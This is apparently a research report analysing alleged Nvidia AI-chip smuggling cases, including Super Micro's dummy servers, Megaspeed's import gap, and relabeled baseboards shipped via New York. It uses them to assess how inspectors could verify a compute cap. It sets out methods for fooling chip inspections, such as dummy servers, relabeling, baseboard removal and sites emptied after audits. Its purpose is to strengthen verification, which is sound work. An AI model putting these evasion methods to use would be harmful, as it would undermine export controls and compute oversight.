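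The brokers prepared the warehouse the day before the inspection, so they had to know when the officials were coming. They also needed time to unpack, label and stack thousands of replicas. An unannounced visit would have left them much less time, but foreign inspectors usually can't enter a private warehouse without someone's consent. Shorter notice would have helped the inspectors less if the dummies were already labeled and in the warehouse.

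### What exposed the scheme

Prosecutors haven't said publicly what first made them suspicious. The FBI, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Justice Department's national security staff investigated together. The released evidence includes the camera footage and accounts of encrypted messages about quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to keep the compliance team from finding out, but investigators could have obtained either after a tip or an unrelated inquiry led them to the defendants. Since at least December 2024, the Commerce Department had been asking how Nvidia's chips reached China, but nothing in the public record links that inquiry to this case.

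Neither the board's review of 11 transactions nor the August count is known to have started the investigation. The December inspection may have contributed, but it came seven months after the largest known shipments. Under a compute cap, that would be far too late to stop a prohibited run.

### The missing data center

Officials and critics of Nvidia argue that someone should have noticed the problem even without counting servers. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-center space to run the servers it bought. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers operating, so a new facility of that size would have been national news. The officials' figure is plausible, since 10,000 H100 servers contain 80,000 chips, which would need about 80 megawatts by the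 rule of thumb Koopmanschap and Barten use, 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips.

By the same rule, the 2,107 servers from the August audit would have needed about 17 megawatts, which is above the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect a data center reliably. An auditor could have asked for the address of the facility meant to house the servers and checked whether it existed, had a large enough grid connection and was drawing power.

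The false leases suggest that the defendants had prepared for questions about capacity. A lease is much easier to fake than a 17-megawatt electricity supply. If the compliance team took the leases as proof, it was relying on evidence from the party it was auditing, as it did when it accepted Company-1's claim to be the end user.

Nvidia rejects the criticism, and nobody has accused it of abetting smuggling. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The spokesperson argued that startups can borrow against their servers, which helps them raise capital and secure data-center space. A young company might therefore reasonably buy servers before it has anywhere to install them.

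That argument may hold for a first order, but it is less persuasive for a customer whose purchases reach $2.5 billion over two years while its servers are still in a warehouse. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, said he had never had a straight answer about how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia if none of the buyers were serving customers in China. Some of those buyers rent computing power to Chinese firms without moving any hardware, so a high volume of imports doesn't prove diversion. Comparing one buyer's orders with its electricity supply is a stronger test because it concerns specific machines.

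Nvidia has since become more cautious. *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (Thailand Business News, November 26, 2026) reports that the company told partners including Dell and Super Micro to suspend deliveries of advanced AI servers to the region. The suspension came ten days after the Commerce Department announced its new license requirement for Thailand and four other countries, and that requirement may fully explain it.

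### Where the prosecution stands

Sun changed his plea from not guilty to guilty on October 8, 2026, on four counts, which AsiaOne lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his written plea agreement to November 12 and reports that it requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for September 8, 2027. His plea confirms that a conspiracy to divert servers existed, but it can't establish what Liaw or Chang did.

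Liaw denies the charges, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison. Reports of his trial date differ. The judge first set it for November 2, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and then moved it to March 2027. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) attributes the delay to a disclosure by Liaw's lawyer that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, whose documents might help the defense. EconoTimes reported on December 1 that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang is believed to be in Taiwan.

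Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, has called the company a victim. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It also said it had dismissed or otherwise disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development. The company disclosed few details of the findings (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*), and it still faced subpoenas from the grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

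### The loss came before any data center

The case gives little support to the objection that many small sites would leak more chips than a few large ones. The servers never reached a declared data center, so nobody had to bribe a guard or exploit careless repair records. They left as whole consignments, under a contract and with the buyer's cooperation. The number and size of Thai data centers made no difference to the route from Taiwan. The same was allegedly true in a separate federal case, in which the U.S. Department of Justice says the defendants ordered 750 servers in the name of a Thai company and intended them for China.

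Under a compute cap, the comparable risk would arise whenever chips move between sites or from a factory to a site. Consolidating chips or breaking up existing large facilities would require such transfers. Leaving chips where they are avoids that risk, whatever the size of the site. When chips do have to move, inspectors could confirm that the machines work at the receiving site before accepting a delivery as complete. In the Super Micro case, that would have meant waiting until Company-1 had installed the servers in a real building.

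Dispersal would make it easier to reuse dummy servers, some of which were allegedly used at two inspections four months apart. If inspectors visited 100 small sites in turn and only counted machines, an operator who controlled several of them could truck one set of dummies from site to site. At a single large site with a complete count, the operator would need one dummy for every missing server. Inspectors could prevent reuse by visiting sites simultaneously or testing a few machines at each, but announced visits by one traveling team would make it easy.

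The alleged role of a co-founder also matters for the earlier estimates of corruption, which treated each site manager as an independent risk. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang could lift holds and influence audits from inside the company that was supposed to be checking the buyer, so they didn't need to recruit someone at every warehouse. The head office of a company that ran many supervised sites would be a similar weak point.

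## The Megaspeed case: the gap between import records and chips counted in data centers

Megaspeed International, a cloud company registered in Singapore, installed tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, rents space for them in data centers that other companies run. Of the known cases, Megaspeed's most resembles a stock of chips dispersed over several sites, whereas Company-1's servers allegedly went to China without reaching a data center. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia had cataloged at its Southeast Asian sites.

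Authorities in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia are investigating, but none has announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The missing chips may simply be in storage.

### A tenant in other companies' buildings

Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a company that buys AI chips and rents out the computing power. It began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that the company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

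Megaspeed set up Speedmatrix in February 2024 with two registered addresses in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Megaspeed nhập ít nhất 4,6 tỷ USD thiết bị Nvidia*. Malaysia's trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as a tenant at data centers in the country. In this arrangement, called co-location, the landlord supplies space, power, cooling and network connections, and the tenant brings its own servers. One landlord was the Singapore-based operator DayOne. That lease was for 18 megawatts, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). By the earlier rule of thumb, that is enough for about 18,000 H100s. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia cataloged would need almost five leases of that size.

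The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix also ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. YTL Power called reports that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The article also says Speedmatrix pledged its computer equipment as collateral to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had financed Megaspeed.

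If investigators conclude that Megaspeed is in practice a Chinese company, the license rule for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad would have applied to it, and some sales to it may have been illegal even if every chip is still in Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites Megaspeed as an example of an opaque corporate structure. Nvidia says that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and managers are outside China.

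### 136,000 chips imported, about 86,000 cataloged

Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports, taken from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a company called Big Trade Data, with a count by Nvidia, whose staff had visited Megaspeed's sites. According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had cataloged servers and racks at the sites "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs."

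The gap of about 50,000 chips is 37% of the imports and would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the chips are B200s, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's. On that basis, it estimates that they are worth about $1.7 billion and have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 26 days.

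Epoch AI includes these chips in a list of diverted or missing ones but doesn't assume that they went to China, and its model allows for the possibility that none did. The chips make up about two-fifths of the computing power on the list, so the known total of alleged diversion depends heavily on an unresolved case.

The published figures also appear inconsistent. According to Cryptopolitan, more than half of the imported GPUs were Blackwells, which leaves fewer than 68,000 older ones. Yet Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers. If so, most of the 86,000 cataloged chips were older models, and they outnumbered the older chips Megaspeed is supposed to have imported. The customs records may have missed some older chips, since Bloomberg's total is a minimum, or Nvidia's catalog may have included chips held elsewhere. Either way, more than 60,000 Blackwells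 could be absent from the data centers, so 50,000 is only a rough measure of the gap.

### Where the other chips might be

The simplest innocent explanation is that Megaspeed had bought more chips than it could install. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the Biden administration's license requirement was due to take effect. A buyer trying to beat that deadline would order chips before finding the power and floor space for them. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware hadn't gone to China. Nvidia declined to say whether the stored chips accounted for the gap.

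Timing could explain another part of the gap, because a further batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025, perhaps after Nvidia's staff had visited. Double counting is also possible. If Megaspeed imported a server into Malaysia and later moved it to Indonesia, the server could appear in both countries' import records. Nobody has reported that this happened, but a total that combines the two countries' records needs to be checked for it.

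Storage becomes a less convincing explanation as time passes. By December 2025, most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months. Megaspeed's 2024 revenue was $294 million, so leaving $1.7 billion in chips idle for half a year would have heavily burdened a company that earns its money by renting out chips.

The incriminating explanation is that some of the chips went on to China, either from a warehouse or after a period in a data center. Apart from the gap itself, the main public reason for suspicion is a 2024 Megaspeed investor presentation that described the company's largest computing cluster as being in "a specific area" of an unnamed country. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the image shown with that description was a rendering of the Yangtze River Delta Project,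 a data center in Shanghai. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, has ties to several of that project's investors. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware there, and companies can exaggerate in investor presentations.

Another possibility is that no chips move. Megaspeed leases Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, and Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit Chinese customers to use chips abroad this way. Under a compute cap, however, an undeclared customer could use declared chips for a prohibited training run. Inspectors could find every server in place and still miss this, so they would also need to check what the chips were computing.

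### What the inspectors saw

US officials had visited one of Speedmatrix's data centers in September 2024, more than a year before Bloomberg reported the gap. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia* reports that US officials found Nvidia products delivered to Megaspeed at Malaysia's Sedenak technology park. Some of the chips were still in boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The New York Times. The officials suspected the chips might be bound for China but had no firm evidence.

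An inspector would expect to find boxed chips both at a site still being fitted out and at one used as a stopover. Inspectors could tell the difference by recording the serial numbers and returning a few months later to look for the same machines. No public account mentions whether the officials did so.

The Commerce Department had opened its investigation earlier in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments on what followed. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, US officials and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, whom the statement describes as the company's chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then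 took over the criminal investigation.

Nvidia continued to vouch publicly for Megaspeed's stock. In mid-November 2025, five months after it had stopped selling to the company, it told Bloomberg that its visits had confirmed that the GPUs "are where they are supposed to be." In mid-December it said that it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. These positions are consistent, since refusing new sales while auditing old ones is a reasonable precaution. But "substantially" doesn't specify how many chips Nvidia had failed to identify. If it had found 98% of 136,000 chips, 2,720 would still be missing, enough for 340 servers. A prohibited run needs 41, about an eighth of that number.

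The "no sell" list may not have stopped deliveries either, since the November 2025 batch arrived five months after the listing. Import records reviewed by Reuters also show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, some of it from a unit of the server maker Gigabyte. Nvidia sells most of its chips through such companies, and orders placed before the listing may still have been on their way.

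### Three investigations and a blacklist

In December 2025, Malaysia's investment and trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations so far. But on November 13, 2026, it announced that it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported the chips Speedmatrix brought into Malaysia. It added that the company "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

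Malaysia has required a permit to export, re-export or transship high-performance US chips since July 2025, so re-exports are regulated even though The Rakyat Post reported that no specific law prohibits them. But most of Megaspeed's chips arrived before the permit requirement began. If any left in May or June 2025, the shipper wouldn't have needed the permit, although a false customs declaration could still have been an offense.

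Singaporean authorities suspect that servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. In February 2026 they barred Huang from re-entering the country because she had given investigators inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that inquiries into the company were still open, according to ABC Color's *Malasia aconseja a centros de datos a cortar vínculo con Megaspeed* (2026).

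On November 23, without waiting for a criminal case, the US Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other firms to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to export, re-export or transfer US-controlled goods to them now needs a license, which officials will normally refuse. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that the bureau cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. That standard doesn't require proof that any of them has diverted a chip. One of the firms, MSFusion, denies any ownership link to Megaspeed, which named it as a subsidiary in 2024.

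Malaysia then advised data-center operators not to host the listed companies, rent them space or provide them with services. DayOne began telling its lenders on November 24 that it was ending the Speedmatrix lease. The leased space is large enough for thousands of servers, and the servers there would have to move if the lease ends. The move would put them on trucks and perhaps in warehouses, which is where Company-1's servers allegedly disappeared. A compute cap that let inspectors close non-compliant sites would create the same risk, and closing many small sites would mean many such moves. Inspectors could reduce the risk by sealing the servers in place and escorting them to their next site.

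### The census

On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said that it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed had apparently published no result by early December.

Ten people could count all 136,000 GPUs in about a week and a half, plus travel between Malaysia and Indonesia. This assumes that the GPUs are all in eight-chip servers, which would make 17,000 servers, and that each server takes two minutes to check. Counting would go faster if the chips were in 72-chip racks.

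A small sample would quickly show whether the gap is real. If 37% of the imported chips are missing, ten serial numbers drawn at random from the sales records have a 99% chance of including at least one from a missing chip. The test requires a list of the chips that should be in the data centers, and the information needed to compile it is scattered. Server makers know which serial numbers they shipped, customs agencies know the declared values, and Megaspeed knows where it put the machines. Nvidia appears to have started its catalog from the hardware in the data centers, and a catalog made that way reveals a shortfall only when someone compares it with an independent total. Journalists made the public comparison, using commercial trade data.

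The Rakyat Post reported that Malaysia's trade minister has since urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them. If Nvidia and the server makers also supplied serial numbers, Malaysian officials could do their own checks on samples of chips. An inspectorate enforcing a compute cap would have a register of buyers and serial numbers from the start.

The census also has a credibility problem, because Megaspeed is the law firm's client and can decide whether to publish the findings. To rule out dummies like those allegedly used in the Super Micro case, a convincing census would read serial numbers from working chips and let an outside party choose some of the machines to test. It would also cover every warehouse, since the most likely innocent explanation for the gap is that the uncounted chips are in storage.

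### A rack traced by its serial number

The best-documented path from Malaysia to China involves a single machine. In November 2026, Bloomberg found filings in which Shanghai Shuoyao had offered an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The rack stood at the Yangtze River Delta Project, and the filings included its serial number. Reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and returned a matching model name.

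The Straits Times reports that Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. Gigabyte acknowledged the sale to Malaysia three days after Bloomberg's article. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the company also believed it had made smaller shipments to the same buyer afterwards. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing that they won't divert its servers, but it can't tell from those promises where the servers are.

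Gigabyte declined to comment when asked whether Megaspeed was a customer. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that the relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation." These links justify an investigation, but they don't prove that the rack ever belonged to Megaspeed or Speedmatrix.

The rack's removal came to light because a borrower recorded its serial number to satisfy a lender. Its size and weight didn't give it away, and no inspector in Malaysia is known to have noticed it was gone. Another company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so Bloomberg found them harder to trace. If each server holds eight chips, they contain 256 in total, about as many as three and a half racks.

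Racks are still easier to inspect, because there are fewer machines to count and inspectors are less likely to accept a repair as the reason for a missing one. This helps only if someone visits the room. Gigabyte had delivered this rack as a sample, which a customer might plausibly have moved for testing or returned.

Ordinary servers appear to have reached the same buyers by air. In May 2025, an $11 million shipment was flown from Malaysia to Shanghai for Kezhan. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis" (housings for data storage machines) but gave the product code for computing servers. The unit price of $264,108 was far too high for a storage chassis but within the range for servers with H100-generation chips.

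At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units. If they were H100 servers, that one delivery was enough for a run that the draft treaty prohibits. Customs officers could check an export document that described 42 valuable machines as cheap boxes, but they might have had nothing to check if the same servers had left in 14 vanloads of three. The shipper evidently judged one large, mislabeled cargo safe enough.

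### Reports of chips removed after inspection

Nobody has said publicly whether the Malaysian customer installed the Gigabyte rack. Cases in which chips ran in a data center, passed an inspection and then left would be more relevant to supervised sites, but there is little evidence of them. The December 2025 Tom's Hardware article *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the GPUs onward. It also lists removing chips from servers after inspection among the methods US authorities had uncovered. The article gives no accuser, location or quantity for the DeepSeek claim, and no specific case of chips being removed after inspection.

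Epoch AI also quotes an account of a broker, calling himself William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips involved as diverted and resold in China. If that is right, the inspection didn't prevent this, although the quoted passage doesn't say where the inspectors went or whether they saw the chips running.

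Both accounts come from press reports and describe allegations that no court has tested. They are much weaker than the evidence in the Super Micro case. Nvidia insisted for years that there was no black market for its products.

The method is practical. The operator needs real chips, a real building and enough power to run the chips while the inspectors are there. Real chips would also pass the hardware tests that expose dummies. The operator depends on the inspectors not returning soon. An unannounced second visit would be especially useful because the draft treaty requires owners to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, so an empty room with no notice on file would be a clear violation.

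Even if the DeepSeek claim is accurate, it involves an operator clearing out a site it had set up for that purpose, not someone taking a few servers from a site whose owner wants to keep them. Such an operator can use one large site as well as ten small ones, though a government would probably notice when a large site stopped drawing power.

### What renting at several sites changed

Renting space at several sites probably made Megaspeed's chip inventory harder for outsiders to track. Nvidia's description of Megaspeed's data centers to Washington differed from the company's public account, so officials couldn't be sure they had a complete list of buildings to visit. Nvidia still cataloged about 86,000 chips across the sites it knew about. The doubt concerns chips that weren't at those sites, and chips could just as easily be missing from the records of a company with one enormous data center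 and several warehouses. Inspectors would gain more from a complete list of storage places than from a smaller number of data centers.

Landlords could also have helped with a census. A co-location operator can meter its tenant's power use, and its security staff can record large deliveries and removals. These records are harder for the tenant to falsify because the landlord keeps them. But a landlord has a reason to keep a good customer happy, and DayOne moved to end the lease only after the blacklisting.

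Power readings would reveal small losses only at small sites. By the earlier rule of thumb, 41 H100 servers draw about a third of a megawatt. Removing them from a space using DayOne's full 18 megawatts would lower consumption by less than 2%, a drop that an ordinary change in workload could easily cause. At a site with 125 servers, the same loss would lower consumption by about a third.

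## Shell buyers and relabeled shipments: cases from the United States, Singapore and Taiwan

Company-1 and Megaspeed each bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Prosecutors have also brought smaller cases, in which the known consignments range from a few dozen chips to several hundred servers. These lots are closer in size to what someone might take from a data center, so they are a better guide to whether smugglers do this.

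A Houston businessman and his company have pleaded guilty. The claims below about everyone else are allegations, though some of the cases may have since advanced. EconoTimes reports guilty pleas and judgments across five US prosecutions, but the only named defendant it links to a plea is Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case.

### Hao Global's two orders

Alan Hao Hsu used his company, Hao Global, to buy Nvidia chips in the United States for customers in China. He and the company pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

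Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker that sells Nvidia hardware, according to The Wire China, which reconstructed the scheme from court documents. Much less may have reached China. The two orders The Wire China describes total 2,880 chips and $66.4 million, and US agents stopped part of the second. In *Criminal Complaint*, Commerce Department agent O'Neill (2025) similarly puts Hao Global's purchases at $60 million or more.

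The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards at $10.8 million. A baseboard is the circuit board inside an AI server that carries its eight chips, so Hsu was buying the valuable part of 60 servers without the chassis, ordinary processors and fans. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that a company in the United States would use them, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. In November a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina and took them to New York, and they were then flown to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

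Lenovo calls this a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. A sale inside the United States needed no export license, so Lenovo's main safeguard was to check whether the buyer could plausibly use the chips. *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (Click2Houston, 2025) reports that Hao Global listed vacant office suites as its business addresses. A visit to one of them would have raised doubts about a $10.8 million order.

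If all 60 boards were full, they carried 480 chips. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, these chips could complete a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about two months, so one ordinary commercial delivery would have been enough for a violation.

In January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a second, larger order of 300 baseboards costing $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 boards. In February, Bureau of Industry and Security agents detained the 32 boards as they were leaving through Atlanta, but nobody has publicly explained why the agents checked them.

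O'Neill writes that on March 14, about a month after the seizure, Hao Global scheduled another pickup from the same seller's distribution center. The chips arrived at a New York warehouse the next day. Investigators may have let the sale go ahead to follow the chips, or Lenovo may not have known about the seizure.

An inspector who counts servers would miss a removed baseboard, because the chassis stays in its rack with its serial number sticker in place and perhaps its lights still on. The inspector would also miss a board swapped for one with older or broken chips. A register of each chip's serial number, as the draft treaty proposes, would help only if inspectors read those numbers from the hardware.

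### The relabeling warehouse

After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York City, where workers allegedly disguised the chips before export. O'Neill sets out the case against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a Brooklyn technology company, who allegedly hired the workers. A separate *Criminal Complaint* by another agent, Fox (2025), covers the case against Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-center services company. Both men have pleaded not guilty.

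Workers allegedly covered the Nvidia labels and barcodes with stickers reading "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't seem to exist. Messages in their group chat mention batches of 60 and 26 units, which O'Neill takes to be baseboards. Trucks then took the goods to a shipping company in New York. From March 12 to at least May 13, 2025, that company filed export records for "adapter" products bound for an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. The filings claimed the goods needed no license and left the export-control classification field blank. The listed exporter's Colorado address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

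One message describes three pallets holding 30 units. At ten boards to a pallet, the 41 boards needed to complete a prohibited run within 90 days would fit on about four pallets, or one small truckload. Someone stealing chips for a hidden cluster would therefore have little trouble moving them, but obtaining and installing them would be much harder.

The export filings could have given the scheme away, because they showed a company with no visible business suddenly exporting adapters. But agents reportedly didn't search the filings until May, after someone had told them about the warehouse. On May 10 they learned that pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China were at a site in New Jersey. An undercover agent visited two days later and watched two men applying labels. The next day, agents removed everything.

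The haul, including goods that arrived late, consisted of 91 baseboards with H200 chips, 20 with older A100s, 31 A100 servers, 14 boxes of ten H200s each and 23 baseboards that agents couldn't identify because the labels had been changed. Fox values it at about $30.3 million. Not all of it came from Hao Global. Discarded shipping documents listed a Massachusetts retailer, and an invoice listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. The warehouse seems to have handled goods from several suppliers, each of whose purchases would have looked smaller than the combined shipment.

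The people waiting for the chips believed that the undercover agent had stolen them, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a theft. Within three days they were asking one of the workers for surveillance footage, license plates and drivers' details. A lawyer sent a demand letter, and a man who allegedly represented the Hong Kong buyer offered $1 million, about 3% of the goods' value, for their return.

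He wanted an inspection first. Yuan allegedly organized a team of six, and on May 27 undercover agents watched them open each box and compare its contents with photographs and an inventory. This check was more thorough than the one auditors allegedly made of 2,107 dummy servers in the Super Micro case. The buyers then wired the money to a government-controlled account. Agents detained the goods again the next morning, when three trucks came to collect them.

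The episode suggests that owners watch for theft more closely than export inspectors watch for smuggling. The intended owners of these chips noticed a loss within days and spent money to recover them. The theft of idle spares, or of a few servers from a very large hall, might go unnoticed for longer. But in the known diversions, whoever was buying or holding the chips cooperated, so nobody close to the chips had a reason to complain.

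The accusations against Yuan also cover a separate batch of chips that his company stored at its Virginia office and storage space for the Hong Kong logistics company. An employee told investigators that Yuan objected to fake labels because they would look suspicious, so the employee removed the Nvidia labels and left the chips unmarked. The account of this batch describes chips in storage on their way abroad, not chips taken from customers' buildings. However, Yuan's company provides data-center services in North America, and a firm like that could be well placed to remove chips from its customers' buildings.

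### Delays in the Houston prosecution

Hsu pleaded guilty 11 months after the first shipment left North Carolina. Prosecutors charged Yuan on November 28, 2025, and Gong on December 2, about eight and a half months after the first suspicious "adapter" filing. They say the wider conspiracy began in November 2023, so some participants may have operated for two years. Hsu was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026.

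A change in US policy has complicated the trial of Gong and Yuan. On the day the Justice Department announced the charges, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s, one of the models in the case, to approved customers in China. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that defense lawyers argued that more information about Trump's deliberations might help prove their client's innocence. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic White House records and had indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused. Prosecutors replied that the records were privileged and that no license covered the 2025 shipments.

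Hoyt withdrew the order in mid-June 2026 and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The dispute shows that changing the rules while cases are pending can complicate them, and a compute cap could have the same problem if the parties raised the limit.

EconoTimes mentions that a court excluded key evidence in one of the five US prosecutions it reviewed, but doesn't identify the case or give the court's reason. The Houston dispute doesn't match that description because it concerned records the defense wanted to see. The judge eventually decided that prosecutors didn't have to produce them.

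### Janford Realtor and 400 older chips

Janford Realtor, in Tampa, Florida, allegedly posed as a real-estate company while buying Nvidia chips for customers in China. Prosecutors say it never took part in a real-estate transaction. In November 2025, federal agents arrested four men, including Janford's two owners and the head of an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied chips (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). The route ran from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand.

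The group allegedly got 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, an average of 200 chips per shipment, or enough to fill 25 eight-chip servers. Law enforcement stopped a third shipment, of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s, and a fourth, of 50 H200s. A later article, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), reports that the government wants the court to order forfeiture of the 50 H200s. Neither account explains what first drew investigators' attention. The arrests came about 13 months after October 2024, the earliest the first shipment could have left.

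An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilization, the 400 A100s would need nearly eight months to complete a run of 10^24 operations. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 by this measure and differs mainly in its memory, so the 50 H200s would take even longer on their own. Small lots like these would matter under a cap if one buyer combined several.

Some of the older chips may have been second-hand. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, four years before Janford bought its A100s, so data centers could have used some of them legitimately and then sold them as surplus. In that case, a buyer would have diverted them after an ordinary sale. The same could be true of the A100 servers in the New Jersey warehouse. None of the accounts confirms this.

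### Earthmade Computer's 27 servers

Among the US cases in this group, the one with the largest alleged value of shipments involves Earthmade Computer, a company in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on October 1, 2026, two days after prosecutors filed an indictment. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that Lui and others allegedly shipped more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. He faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The available court records did not yet list a lawyer for him.

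The route went through Malaysia and Singapore. Exporting these chips there did not require a US license at the time. Lui and his associates allegedly gave US manufacturers false documents naming end users in those countries. Freight forwarders then sent the servers on. Buyers in China allegedly included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

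Prosecutors say Lui bought 27 H100 servers in one order for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, and that a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. It is unclear why the email was sent or what the official did about it. If the allegation is right, the official was told in writing well before the arrest that the servers had left Malaysia.

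The 27 servers held 216 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^24 operations in about four and a half months at 40% utilization. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 40 such orders. The number and size of the orders aren't public, but a steady business in lots of this size would explain how a small company could allegedly move so much hardware. Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, and an auditor might have asked why shipping companies were paying so much for goods.

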